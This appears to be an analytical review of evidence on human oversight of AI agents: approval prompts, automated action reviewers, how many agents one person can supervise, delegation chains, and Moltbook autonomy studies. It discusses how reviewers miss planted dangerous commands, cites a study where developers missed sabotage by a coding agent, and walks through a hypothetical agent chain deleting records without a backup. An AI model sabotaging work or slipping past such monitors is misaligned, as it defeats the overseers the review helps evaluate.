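The overcautious reviewer and the inattentive one both approve 97% of requests, although the first catches every dangerous one and the second catches none. The perfect reviewer approves more than either. An approval rate can limit detection, since a reviewer who rejects 3% of requests must miss some dangerous ones if more than 3% are dangerous. If fewer than 3% are dangerous, a 97% approval rate is compatible with any detection rate from zero to 100%.

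OpenAI's automated reviewer approves an even higher share, around 99% of the actions it reviews (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Approval fatigue can't be the reason, because the reviewer is automated.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't accept everything. A plan is probably easier to judge than a raw command, and it gives users more to disagree with. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

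The 97% figure also leaves out commands that run without a permission prompt. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (text commands that control a computer).

### One dangerous command among routine ones

To measure how well people detect dangerous requests, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic therefore planted dangerous requests in a coding study, for which it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approving it did nothing harmful.

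The testers stopped 143 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands the testers approved and allowed six they stopped. The rest of the table is calculated from these figures.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
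| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the person and the check, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped, less than one percentage point more than with the check alone. People stopped about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

The share of testers who caught the dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed level. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but the experiment can't separate it from other explanations. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the command appeared. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50, they would make up more of the later group. Without false-alarm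 rates, it is also unclear whether the later testers noticed less or were more reluctant to reject anything.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify making the automated check the default in Claude Code, and the company promotes the longer unattended runs that the check allows. Zhu and Cai say companies' tests of their own products commonly lack independent replication, complete denominators and fair comparison. This experiment has a clear denominator and tested people and the check on the same commands. But a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so a fair comparison also needs false-alarm rates from the same experiment.

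Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of the March version, found a higher miss rate in deliberately ambiguous situations.

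People may have been less careful in the test than they are at work because the project wasn't theirs, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. The planted command also tested only whether they would notice a rare and unexpected danger, not whether they would notice an agent gradually drifting away from its task. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch problems in their own work. It is much better evidence that an approval step can fail badly, since 910 people approved a clearly dangerous command.

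### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant requests for confirmation don't produce safe behaviour and that the automated check is a better solution, but noted that it had still missed 11% of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that the check protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in what they read. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

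Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment. The closest large data set comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 of their decisions. The average player caught 66% of threats, nearly five times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. But players knew they were looking for threats, and about a third of the commands were threats. Some players had high catch rates because they blocked almost everything. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

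Developers also admit to approving actions carelessly on their own projects. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can miss harmful actions because an agent can delete data or read a password while writing code, and the finished code may contain no sign of it.

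Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. These are self-reports from volunteers, so they support the experiment's general finding but not its exact detection rate.

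### Checking an agent's finished work

People might do better if they reviewed a finished job with an explanation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system that browses the web for its user, shows its steps and asks for approval before irreversible actions.

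In the first study, participants ran the agent on three tasks at once and could edit its plan or take over the browser. Together, the participants and the agent got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. In six of the price comparisons, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer.

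The second study compared three kinds of summary of the agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind was tested on different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

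For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the original. Each participant judged four answers with each interface, two right and two wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole gain came from rejecting fewer right answers, down from two to zero.

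Participants also found errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, though with so few people this difference could be chance. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. A company that surveyed its reviewers might therefore conclude that the new interface had improved oversight, even though the reviewers were missing just as many errors.

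A larger experiment found the same gap between confidence and detection. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code passed the automatic tests but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

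In 65 of the 71 cases, they tried to check the code beyond running the required tests, but their checks were often too general, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they failed to recognise what it meant. People who fixed a defect spent nearly twice as long on the task and a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A log that counts clicks and messages would not record the pauses that went with better oversight.

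Feedback can improve performance. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may also have helped. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. The last figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a single success may be enough for people to relax again.

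### Does an automated check count as human oversight?

When a company says its agents' actions were "reviewed", the reviewer may now be another AI model. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. OpenAI offers a similar option in Codex.

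Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a restricted area and need no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would interrupt the user. Automated review approves 713 of them and rejects seven. The agent finds a safer alternative for four of the seven and asks the user about the other three. Automated review therefore raises the share of actions without human involvement from 92.8% to 99.97%, though the agent is doing the same job.

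There is a reasonable case for calling this human oversight, since people choose the limits, can revise them and still answer the hardest questions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers' oversight work includes setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it and reviewing its work afterwards. Approving each action is therefore only one way to oversee an agent. Sterz and colleagues say that selecting which outputs a person reviews can improve epistemic access. Someone with three requests to consider can study each more closely than someone with 720. If oversight is meant to reduce risk, it would be odd to prefer a human reviewer who misses far more.

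One argument against counting the check as human oversight is that no person knew about the 713 approved actions beforehand or decided whether the agent should take them, unless the user happened to be watching. Sterz and colleagues define human oversight as supervision by at least one natural person, and someone who wrote a rule last month doesn't know what the agent is about to do today. The check also determines which cases people see, so a dangerous action that it wrongly approves never reaches them. OpenAI's own title describes the arrangement as working "without synchronous human oversight".

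Both arguments are right, the case for human oversight about the system as a whole and the case against about individual actions. People may still oversee the system if they set its limits, can understand its records and can stop it in time. But if only an automated check reviewed an action and nobody was watching, no human oversaw that action when it happened. The action may still have been safer than one a tired person approved, so a company can truthfully claim better protection without claiming human review.

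Anthropic explains that when a planner agent instructs a worker agent, the instruction looks like a user request within the worker's session, so every task seems authorised. Anthropic's check therefore also runs when one agent hands work to another. Otherwise, a reviewer could confirm that a worker had followed its instructions even though no person had asked for the task.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the live systems a business depends on. Its experiment suggests that fewer prompts alone won't make that review reliable, since testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. A warning about what might be wrong could help more. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people readily identified faulty code when a failed test pointed to the problem, but often missed it when every test passed.

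## How many agents can one person oversee?

A person who supervises ten agents can give each only a tenth of the attention they could give a single agent. Robotics researchers have worked on this problem since the early 2000s, and they call the number of machines one operator can handle "fan-out".

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed fan-out as a measure of how far a robot stretches its operator's attention. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give it as:

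N = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is the average time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is the average time the operator needs to restore performance to that level. For software agents, neglect time is roughly how long an agent can safely run unattended, and interaction time is how long one check takes.

If an agent can run for 9 minutes and a check takes 1 minute, the person can check nine other agents while the first one runs, so N is 10. If a check takes 3 minutes, the person can check only three others in that time, so N is 4.

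Neglect time depends on the performance standard as well as the agent, since a stricter standard means more frequent checks. It is also an average, so it is a poor guide to rare disasters. An agent that usually runs well for 9 minutes could still delete the wrong folder in the first minute. METR's time horizons don't measure neglect time.

Faster agents can be harder to oversee. In one experiment in *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004), people kept an average of 4.4 slow robots busy at once, but only 1.6 when the same type of robot moved five times as fast, because the robots ran into obstacles sooner. If an agent does the same work 2.5 times as fast and makes mistakes at the same rate per step, its neglect time (how long it can work without attention) falls from 9 minutes to 3.6. If each check takes one minute, the number of agents one person can oversee (N) falls from 10 to 4.

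### Why the formula gives an upper limit

With ten agents, the person in the first example is busy every minute of the day. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, the person could oversee seven agents instead of ten.

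The formula also assumes that agents need attention one after another, but in practice their requests often coincide. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows two Codex agents that have both stopped to ask the same person a question, so one has to wait. One asks which time zone defines a business day, and the other asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

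A standard queueing model shows how quickly such waits build up. Suppose each agent runs for an average of 9 minutes before it stops for attention, and each check takes an average of 1 minute, with both times exponentially distributed.

| Agents | Average wait before a check | Share of the person's time spent checking | Agents running at a typical moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 minutes | 48% | 4.3 |
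| 10 | 2.0 minutes | 83% | 7.5 |
| 15 | 5.3 minutes | 98% | 8.8 |

Going from ten agents to fifteen adds only 1.3 running agents but more than doubles the wait. These agents stop while they wait, but an agent that keeps working can spend the five-minute wait building on a mistake.

The order in which the person answers also matters. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that ranks each agent's question separately always gives the best order, because the penalty for a delay depends on what else is waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cut the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. They assume that the person always answers correctly, so their model covers how to divide the person's attention but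 not how fatigue affects the answers.

Switching between agents takes time too. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps take longer as the number of robots grows. If these steps add a minute to each one-minute check, the limit falls from ten agents to five. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who run several coding agents at once, includes an interview with a developer who "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot" in another session.

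Finally, the formula applies to robots that work independently, but agents in a group often use each other's results. In the report-writing run, the third worker drafted its text from the second worker's outdated employment table. Anyone who found the mistake after that would have had to correct both agents' work, so the check would have taken longer than the formula allows.

### What happens when people try it

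Olsen and Wood had people race to search mazes using 18 simulated robots. Robots that stopped at every obstacle kept their operators so busy that only 1.5 were active on average. With robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles, the average was 5.1, rising to 9.1 in less cluttered mazes. The controls were the same each time, so no single number describes how many robots a person can handle.

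When Olsen and Wood measured neglect time in advance, without an operator, they consistently overestimated it, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end and often didn't trust it to solve small problems. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can run by itself from how long its operator *thinks* it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. Suppose an agent can run for 9 minutes and each check takes one minute. An overseer who trusts the agent for only 4 minutes can handle at most five agents, while one who trusts it for 20 minutes may take on 21 and leave each unattended for 11 minutes too long.

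Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people, most of them with military or pilot training, to supervise four simulated drones each. They added waiting time, WT, to the formula:

N = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Two minutes of waiting would reduce the ten agents in the first example to four. In the experiment, waiting lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67%, depending on the version of the software. These percentages are rough because only three people used each version. Operators lost an average of 35 seconds to queues and 264 seconds to problems they hadn't noticed. A queueing model leaves out the delay from unnoticed problems, because a problem joins the queue only after someone notices it.

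Evidence on language-model agents is newer and covers errors less. Eight of the 14 experienced developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran three sessions at once. They sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question they had never seen. Running three at once is not yet the norm. In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex users, just over 10% ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

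Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows which agents need attention, and tested it with 16 developers on 20-minute coding tasks. With the dashboard, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.3 to 3.3, and developers completed 63% more tasks per minute. They also said they would be comfortable supervising four agents, up from 2.6 without the dashboard. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The study shows that people can keep more agents working, but it didn't test whether they can check the additional work, because the developers didn't have to review or merge the code.

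None of these studies of language-model agents both planted errors and varied the number of agents, so it is unknown how much a person's detection rate changes between one agent and ten. It probably falls, since people already miss many errors with a single agent and become less vigilant over a long session.

### Following one approval down a chain

A person may start far fewer agents than end up working. Suppose a planner agent proposes to find duplicate records in a company's customer list, merge them and tell the customers. The person in charge approves the plan.

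| Time | Who acts | What happens | What an objection could still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Person | Approves the three-line plan | Everything |
| 10:01 | Planner | Gives three workers the finding, merging and emailing, and doesn't ask for a backup | Everything |
| 10:04 | Matching agent, called by the first worker | Decides that two records with the same surname and address are duplicates | Everything |
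| 10:06 | Second worker | Starts to merge 400 pairs, deleting one record from each | Merges that haven't happened yet |
| 10:10 | Email agent, called by the third worker | Starts to email the 400 remaining customers | Emails that haven't gone out yet |

The matching rule merges parents and adult children who live together into one customer record. The person approved a goal and never saw this rule. Her objection would have been most useful between 10:04 and 10:06, when the rule existed and every record was intact, but nothing prompted her to look. Someone reading the log later might identify the step at 10:04 as decisive, but too late to save the records.

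A stop button would have limited the damage after 10:06 only if it stopped every agent in the chain. If it had stopped the planner but not the email agent, the emails would have continued.

Some products already delegate in this way. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, the model in the command-line version of Codex can choose when to start another agent and what task to give it. A depth limit stops agents from creating further agents indefinitely. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a similar study, describes settings that turn delegation off, allow it only on explicit request, or let the model delegate unprompted. A customer who allows delegation only on explicit request would at least know that it was happening.

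Delegation can also start very early. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that in Codex runs that used sub-agents, the first sub-agent started at a median of 4% of the way through the trace. If someone approves a plan and next checks in halfway through, other agents will usually have already made some of the decisions.

### Where to spend limited attention

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report treats it as impossible for people to approve every action in a long chain. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points instead, with more scrutiny for actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse.

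In the customer-list example, one pause at 10:06 that showed ten sample pairs could have revealed the problem. Fewer pauses also leave more time for each. If each agent can work for 45 minutes between decisions, one person could spend three minutes on each decision and still handle up to 16 agents, provided the agents are safe in between. But someone must sort actions by risk in advance, and agents must wait at each pause. The sorting can also miss risky actions. For example, a list of dangerous actions would probably omit choosing a matching rule, because that step deletes nothing. The experiments on approval prompts described earlier tested people overseeing single agents, so they don't show how well risk-based pauses work across a group.

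With batch review, the person checks many results in one sitting and spends less time switching. But if errors occur evenly and reviews are hourly, an average of half an hour passes before anyone could see an error, and by then the emails have gone out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested reviews of finished tasks, but not batches from a group of agents. Participants in their first study wanted to leave the agent running and return later, but its long record made it hard to catch up.

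Monitoring by exception leaves the agents running unless the person objects or an alarm goes off. Cummings and Mitchell tested a version in which the software announced each weapon launch and gave the operator 30 seconds to veto it. Predicted capacity was still 36% lower than under the original formula, because operators overlooked other problems. The veto window also has to be longer than the time a decision waits for the person's attention. With ten agents and an average wait of two minutes, a 30-second window will often close before the person gets to it.

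Alarms don't guarantee a good decision either. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code, which suggests that warnings help but aren't enough. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper on responsibility for agents, points out that a monitor that is itself an AI agent is exposed to the same risks as the agents it watches. Reid and colleagues add that agents can overwhelm their reviewers long before any visible failure, so a month without visible failures is weak evidence that the monitoring works.

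The Singapore Consensus's companion report also recommends that one party oversee the whole chain when agents delegate work or cross organisational boundaries. It assigns this to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that passes work between agents. This would help if three companies ran the three workers and each assumed that another was checking the merge. The responsible party would need access to the other companies' records and the power to stop their agents, which those companies may be reluctant to grant. It would also need enough staff, because one person responsible for 50 agents still has limited time to check them. This is a recommendation rather than an experimental result, and the companion report lists the governance of multi-agent systems among the problems that still need work.

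These remedies suit different actions. A company could use batch review for draft text, alarms for unusual database queries and a mandatory pause before deletion, with one party responsible for making sure that no action is left uncovered.

### What to measure in the whole system

The quality of a single approval is weak evidence of how well a person oversees a group of agents, so four additional measures would help. The last column applies them to the customer-list example, assuming that the person learned of the mistake from a complaint at 10:40.

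| Measure | How to count it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per overseer | The highest number of agents active in one period for each person on duty, including agents that other agents started | 6, though the person dealt only with the planner |
| Delay from error to human notice | The time from the faulty action until a person recognises the problem | 36 minutes |
| Irreversible actions a person could have stopped | The share for which someone had the relevant information, a working way to object and enough time | 0 of 800 (400 deletions and 400 emails) |
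| Depth below the last human decision | The number of handovers from the person's decision to the agent that acts | 3 for the matching agent |

Pausing at 10:06 to show the person sample pairs would have raised the third result to 800 of 800, since the emails depended on the merges. This would have been true even if the person had looked at the samples and approved them. This measure therefore shows whether people had a real opportunity to intervene, and the detection rate shows how well they used it.

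Each measure can mislead on its own. A developer could combine six agents into one, which would lower the number of agents and the depth without giving anyone more control. The delay covers only the errors that somebody eventually notices, so a company with inattentive overseers might report a short delay.

Planting errors in the agents' work would solve that problem. A useful experiment would randomly assign overseers to one, three or ten agents doing similar work, plant the same kinds of error in each group, and record detection rates, false alarms and delays. Some errors should start several handovers down the chain from the overseer, where an approval prompt is least likely to reveal them. A company that says one employee can safely oversee ten agents should be able to show how many such errors its employees catch, and how many they catch in time.

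## Can outsiders tell whether agents acted on their own?

A company that runs a group of agents can test its overseers because it holds the records and can plant errors. Outsiders usually see only what agents do in public, such as the posts they publish or the web pages they request. The best-studied case of inferring human involvement from such evidence is Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site that Matt Schlicht opened for AI agents in late January 2026.

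According to Desmarais's *AI or human?*, Moltbook let humans watch but claimed that "no humans are allowed" to post. Within days, its accounts had debated their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Some prominent commentators thought this was the start of something momentous. Whether they were right depended partly on whether agents or people had come up with the posts.

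### Who could post?

Researchers at the security company Wiz soon found that anyone could read Moltbook's database. The site's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. Moltbook set no limit on registrations, so the number of agents was easy to inflate. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes a researcher who showed that one agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

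The database contained a key for each agent, and anyone with the key could post and send messages as that agent. Moltbook secured the data after Wiz reported the problem. Desmarais also describes Peter Girnus, a product manager who said he had posed as an agent on the site. He was behind one of its most popular posts, a manifesto promising the end of the "age of humans".

The flaw let people post as agents, so Moltbook couldn't guarantee its claim, but it isn't evidence of how often people did this. The ratio of agents to owners is also ambiguous, because someone with 88 agents has little time to write posts for each one.

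Fixing the database didn't settle whether agents were acting on their own. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people ran spam campaigns by getting around Moltbook's check for agents. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied posts from April and May and still could not verify that every account was non-human.

### Reading autonomy from a schedule

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate how many agents acted without human prompting. Moltbook's agents typically run on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent active on its owner's computer. A timer called a heartbeat wakes the agent, which reads the site, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant again. Li expects heartbeats to be at least four hours apart. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person who tells it to post immediately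 will disrupt this pattern.

The method has four steps:

1. List the times of an account's posts and calculate the gaps between them. Leave out comments, because an agent may comment at any time when another account mentions it.
2. Discard gaps under one second, which are probably duplicate submissions, and keep only accounts with at least five posts.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps, *s*, by their mean, *m*. The result is the coefficient of variation, *c* = *s*/*m*.
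4. Label the account autonomous if *c* is below 0.5 and human-influenced if it is above 1. Anything in between is unclear.

An account with four gaps of exactly four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours also averages four hours, but it scores about 1.16 and counts as human-influenced.

Li's revised paper, dated 12 February, covers 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. The other 82% of accounts had posted too rarely.

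### Two versions, two sets of results

Li had released an earlier version five days before, and press coverage such as Desmarais's article used that version's figures. Some differences between the two versions bear on whether the method works.

| | First version, 7 February | Revised version, 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts classified | 7,807, with at least three posts | 9,838, with at least five posts |
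| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |
| Do content and ownership agree with timing? | Yes, weakly | No association |
| Irregular accounts among early returners after the shutdown | 87.7%, against 36.9% overall | 87.7%, against 36.9% overall |

Li attributes the lower autonomous share to two changes: using only the times of posts, and observing for longer, which exposed irregular behaviour in accounts that had looked regular at first. Neither change shows whether irregular accounts really had more human involvement, because that would require checking that the labels agree with other evidence.

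In the first version, Li found that owners with no followers on X, whose accounts might be disposable, ran 18.3% of the agents with the most regular timing and 28.5% of those with the most irregular timing. A score for content such as advertising and signs of an assigned task also roughly doubled between the two groups, from 0.057 to 0.118. Both relationships were weak, and timing accounted for only about 3% of the variation in content scores. But Li argued that there would be no relationship at all if the timing measure were picking up only random variation.

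In the revised version, Li found no link between timing and either content or ownership. Li now takes this to mean that the three capture different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, since an owner could set an agent to post advertisements on a strict timer. But by the first version's reasoning, random variation would also produce this result. A change in the content measure may partly explain it, because Li had a language model score the posts in the first version and used simpler pattern matching in the second. That change can't explain why the link with ownership disappeared, since Li describes the same method of classifying owners in both versions.

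### The shutdown as a test

The revised paper has no support from content or ownership, so it relies mainly on a natural experiment. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-operated agents came back first.

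The 36.9% comes from the first version, in which 2,877 of 7,807 accounts were irregular. The overall share in the revised data is 54.8%, which would narrow the difference from 51 percentage points to 33. The 87.7% would also need recalculating, because the revised version classifies a different set of accounts. The statistical test result is the same to two decimal places in both versions, so Li appears to have carried the comparison over unchanged.

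Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February. This can be consistent with the 87.7%, since irregular accounts could have dominated the first six hours and regular ones the following days. But Li's explanations for the two figures conflict. Li says the 87.7% arose because the reset forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand, which delayed the scheduled ones, and the 47.9% arose because scheduled agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before human operators returned.

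If every owner had to reconnect their agent after the restart, an agent's early return mostly shows that its owner was paying attention. An owner who noticed the restart immediately could have reconnected the agent and then left it to post on its own schedule.

### How an outage makes a scheduled agent look human

The shutdown may have distorted the measure it was supposed to validate. Suppose an agent posts every four hours without human prompting, and the shutdown leaves one gap of 44 hours. The agent's record contains ten gaps, nine of 4 hours and one of 44.

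- The mean is (9 × 4 + 44) / 10 = 8 hours.
- The variance is (9 × (4 − 8)² + (44 − 8)²) / 10 = 144, so the standard deviation is 12 hours.
- The ratio is 12 / 8 = 1.5.

Li's method would label this agent human-influenced, although it never missed a post while the site was working. Without the outage, it would have scored 0. A longer record helps little. Over a full fourteen days, an agent on the same schedule would have 73 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, and would still score about 1.02.

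Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but not the gap caused by the outage. If that gap stayed in, it could produce much of the pattern that Li treats as validation. Accounts that posted within hours of the restart had probably posted before the shutdown too, so their records would include the long gap and look irregular. The 47.9% figure comes from a period that began with the restart, so the data would not include the gap and more accounts would look regular. The outage can't explain why only 9.2% looked autonomous before the shutdown, but owners may well have been prompting their new agents by hand in those first days.

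Li has published the analysis code, so someone could recalculate the ratios without the outage, but they would first have to establish when it happened. In the methods section, Li dates it from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is nearly 68 hours. In the introduction, Li says the site went offline on 1 February, which fits 44 hours better. But Li counts 101 comments by four accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been down all day whichever start date is right. Li warns in an author's note that errors may remain, because the whole study took less than three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools.

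Scheduled agents can also look irregular without an outage, because a heartbeat only prompts an agent to check the site, and the agent may decide not to post. If it posts with probability *p* at each check, independently of what it did before, the expected ratio is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half its checks scores about 0.71, which counts as unclear. To score below 0.5, it must post at more than three-quarters of its checks. Li's method could therefore miss many agents that chose for themselves when to post, which is arguably a better sign of autonomy than posting every time the timer goes off.

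### Did people start the viral trends?

Li concludes that people drove the posts that made Moltbook famous. For each of six trends, including talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, Li found the first account to post about it. The timing method classified three of these accounts as irregular and one as unclear, and could not classify the other two. Li stresses that none was clearly autonomous.

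That is weak evidence, because only 15.3% of accounts were autonomous by Li's measure. Four accounts picked at random would have about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) of including no autonomous ones, so the result would be unsurprising even if human prompting had nothing to do with which posts started a trend.

Li also points out that hostile posts about humans fell from 0.43% of content before the shutdown to 0.06% after it. This could mean that the posts depended on people, but posts that mentioned "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li attributes that drop to a disruption of the site's own suggested topics. The site was also growing quickly, so a trend's share of posts could fall because thousands of new agents were discussing something else. People may have started some or all of these trends, as Girnus's account suggests, but the timing data can't establish which ones.

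### Irregular but automated

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026), a University of Passau study, collected 1.3 million Moltbook posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. It calculated the same ratio for the 100 most active agents that were still active near the end. Ninety-nine had a ratio of at least 0.7, which the study classes as irregular. These agents were also plainly automated. The busiest performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. Across all 100, about a quarter of the gaps were shorter than a second, and the agents acted in rapid bursts separated by idle periods.

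The study by Zerhoudi and colleagues shows that irregular activity is poor evidence that a person was directing an agent, but it doesn't prove that Li mislabelled particular accounts. Li measured only posts, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues measured posts and comments together. An agent that starts on schedule, publishes one post and then writes twenty comments in a minute could be regular by Li's measure and irregular by theirs. The 100 busiest agents are also unlikely to be typical of more than 120,000.

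The two studies also report different schedules. Zerhoudi and colleagues quote an instruction for agents to check Moltbook if 30 minutes have passed since the last check, while Li describes a minimum of four hours. A change of schedule partway through would affect an agent's score, although the length of the interval alone wouldn't, because dividing by the mean cancels it out. An agent that posted every four hours for one day and every half hour the next would score about 1.24. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to the site's instructions during their 40 days, some of which altered agents' behaviour immediately.

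*Autoreflection* (2026), an essay on how agents describe themselves, lists further innocent reasons for irregular posting. Another account may mention the agent, the site may reject a post and make the agent retry, or the owner may close a laptop or run out of credit. In one of the essay's examples, an agent called eudaemon_0 published two comments of more than 700 characters each within a thousandth of a second. Nobody could have typed both in that time, although someone could have prepared them in advance.

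*Autoreflection* concludes that regular timing can show conclusively whether agents acted on their own, while irregular timing is only a clue. This is right about whether software triggered the posts but goes too far about whether people were involved, because an owner can write a week of posts in an afternoon and have a timer publish them. Li acknowledges that owners could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling their prompts.

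In Li's evidence of fake engagement, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the first ten days, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median interval between their comments was 12 seconds. Li takes this mechanical precision as evidence that one person controlled all four, although in the heartbeat analysis such precision counts as evidence that nobody was involved. Both inferences might be correct, but timing can't distinguish the two cases, because in each it shows only that software sent the messages.

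*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) classified 62.8% of 2.19 million Moltbook posts as commands for cryptocurrency tokens rather than conversation. These commands may be fully automated, but they aren't the kind of autonomous discussion that made Moltbook famous.

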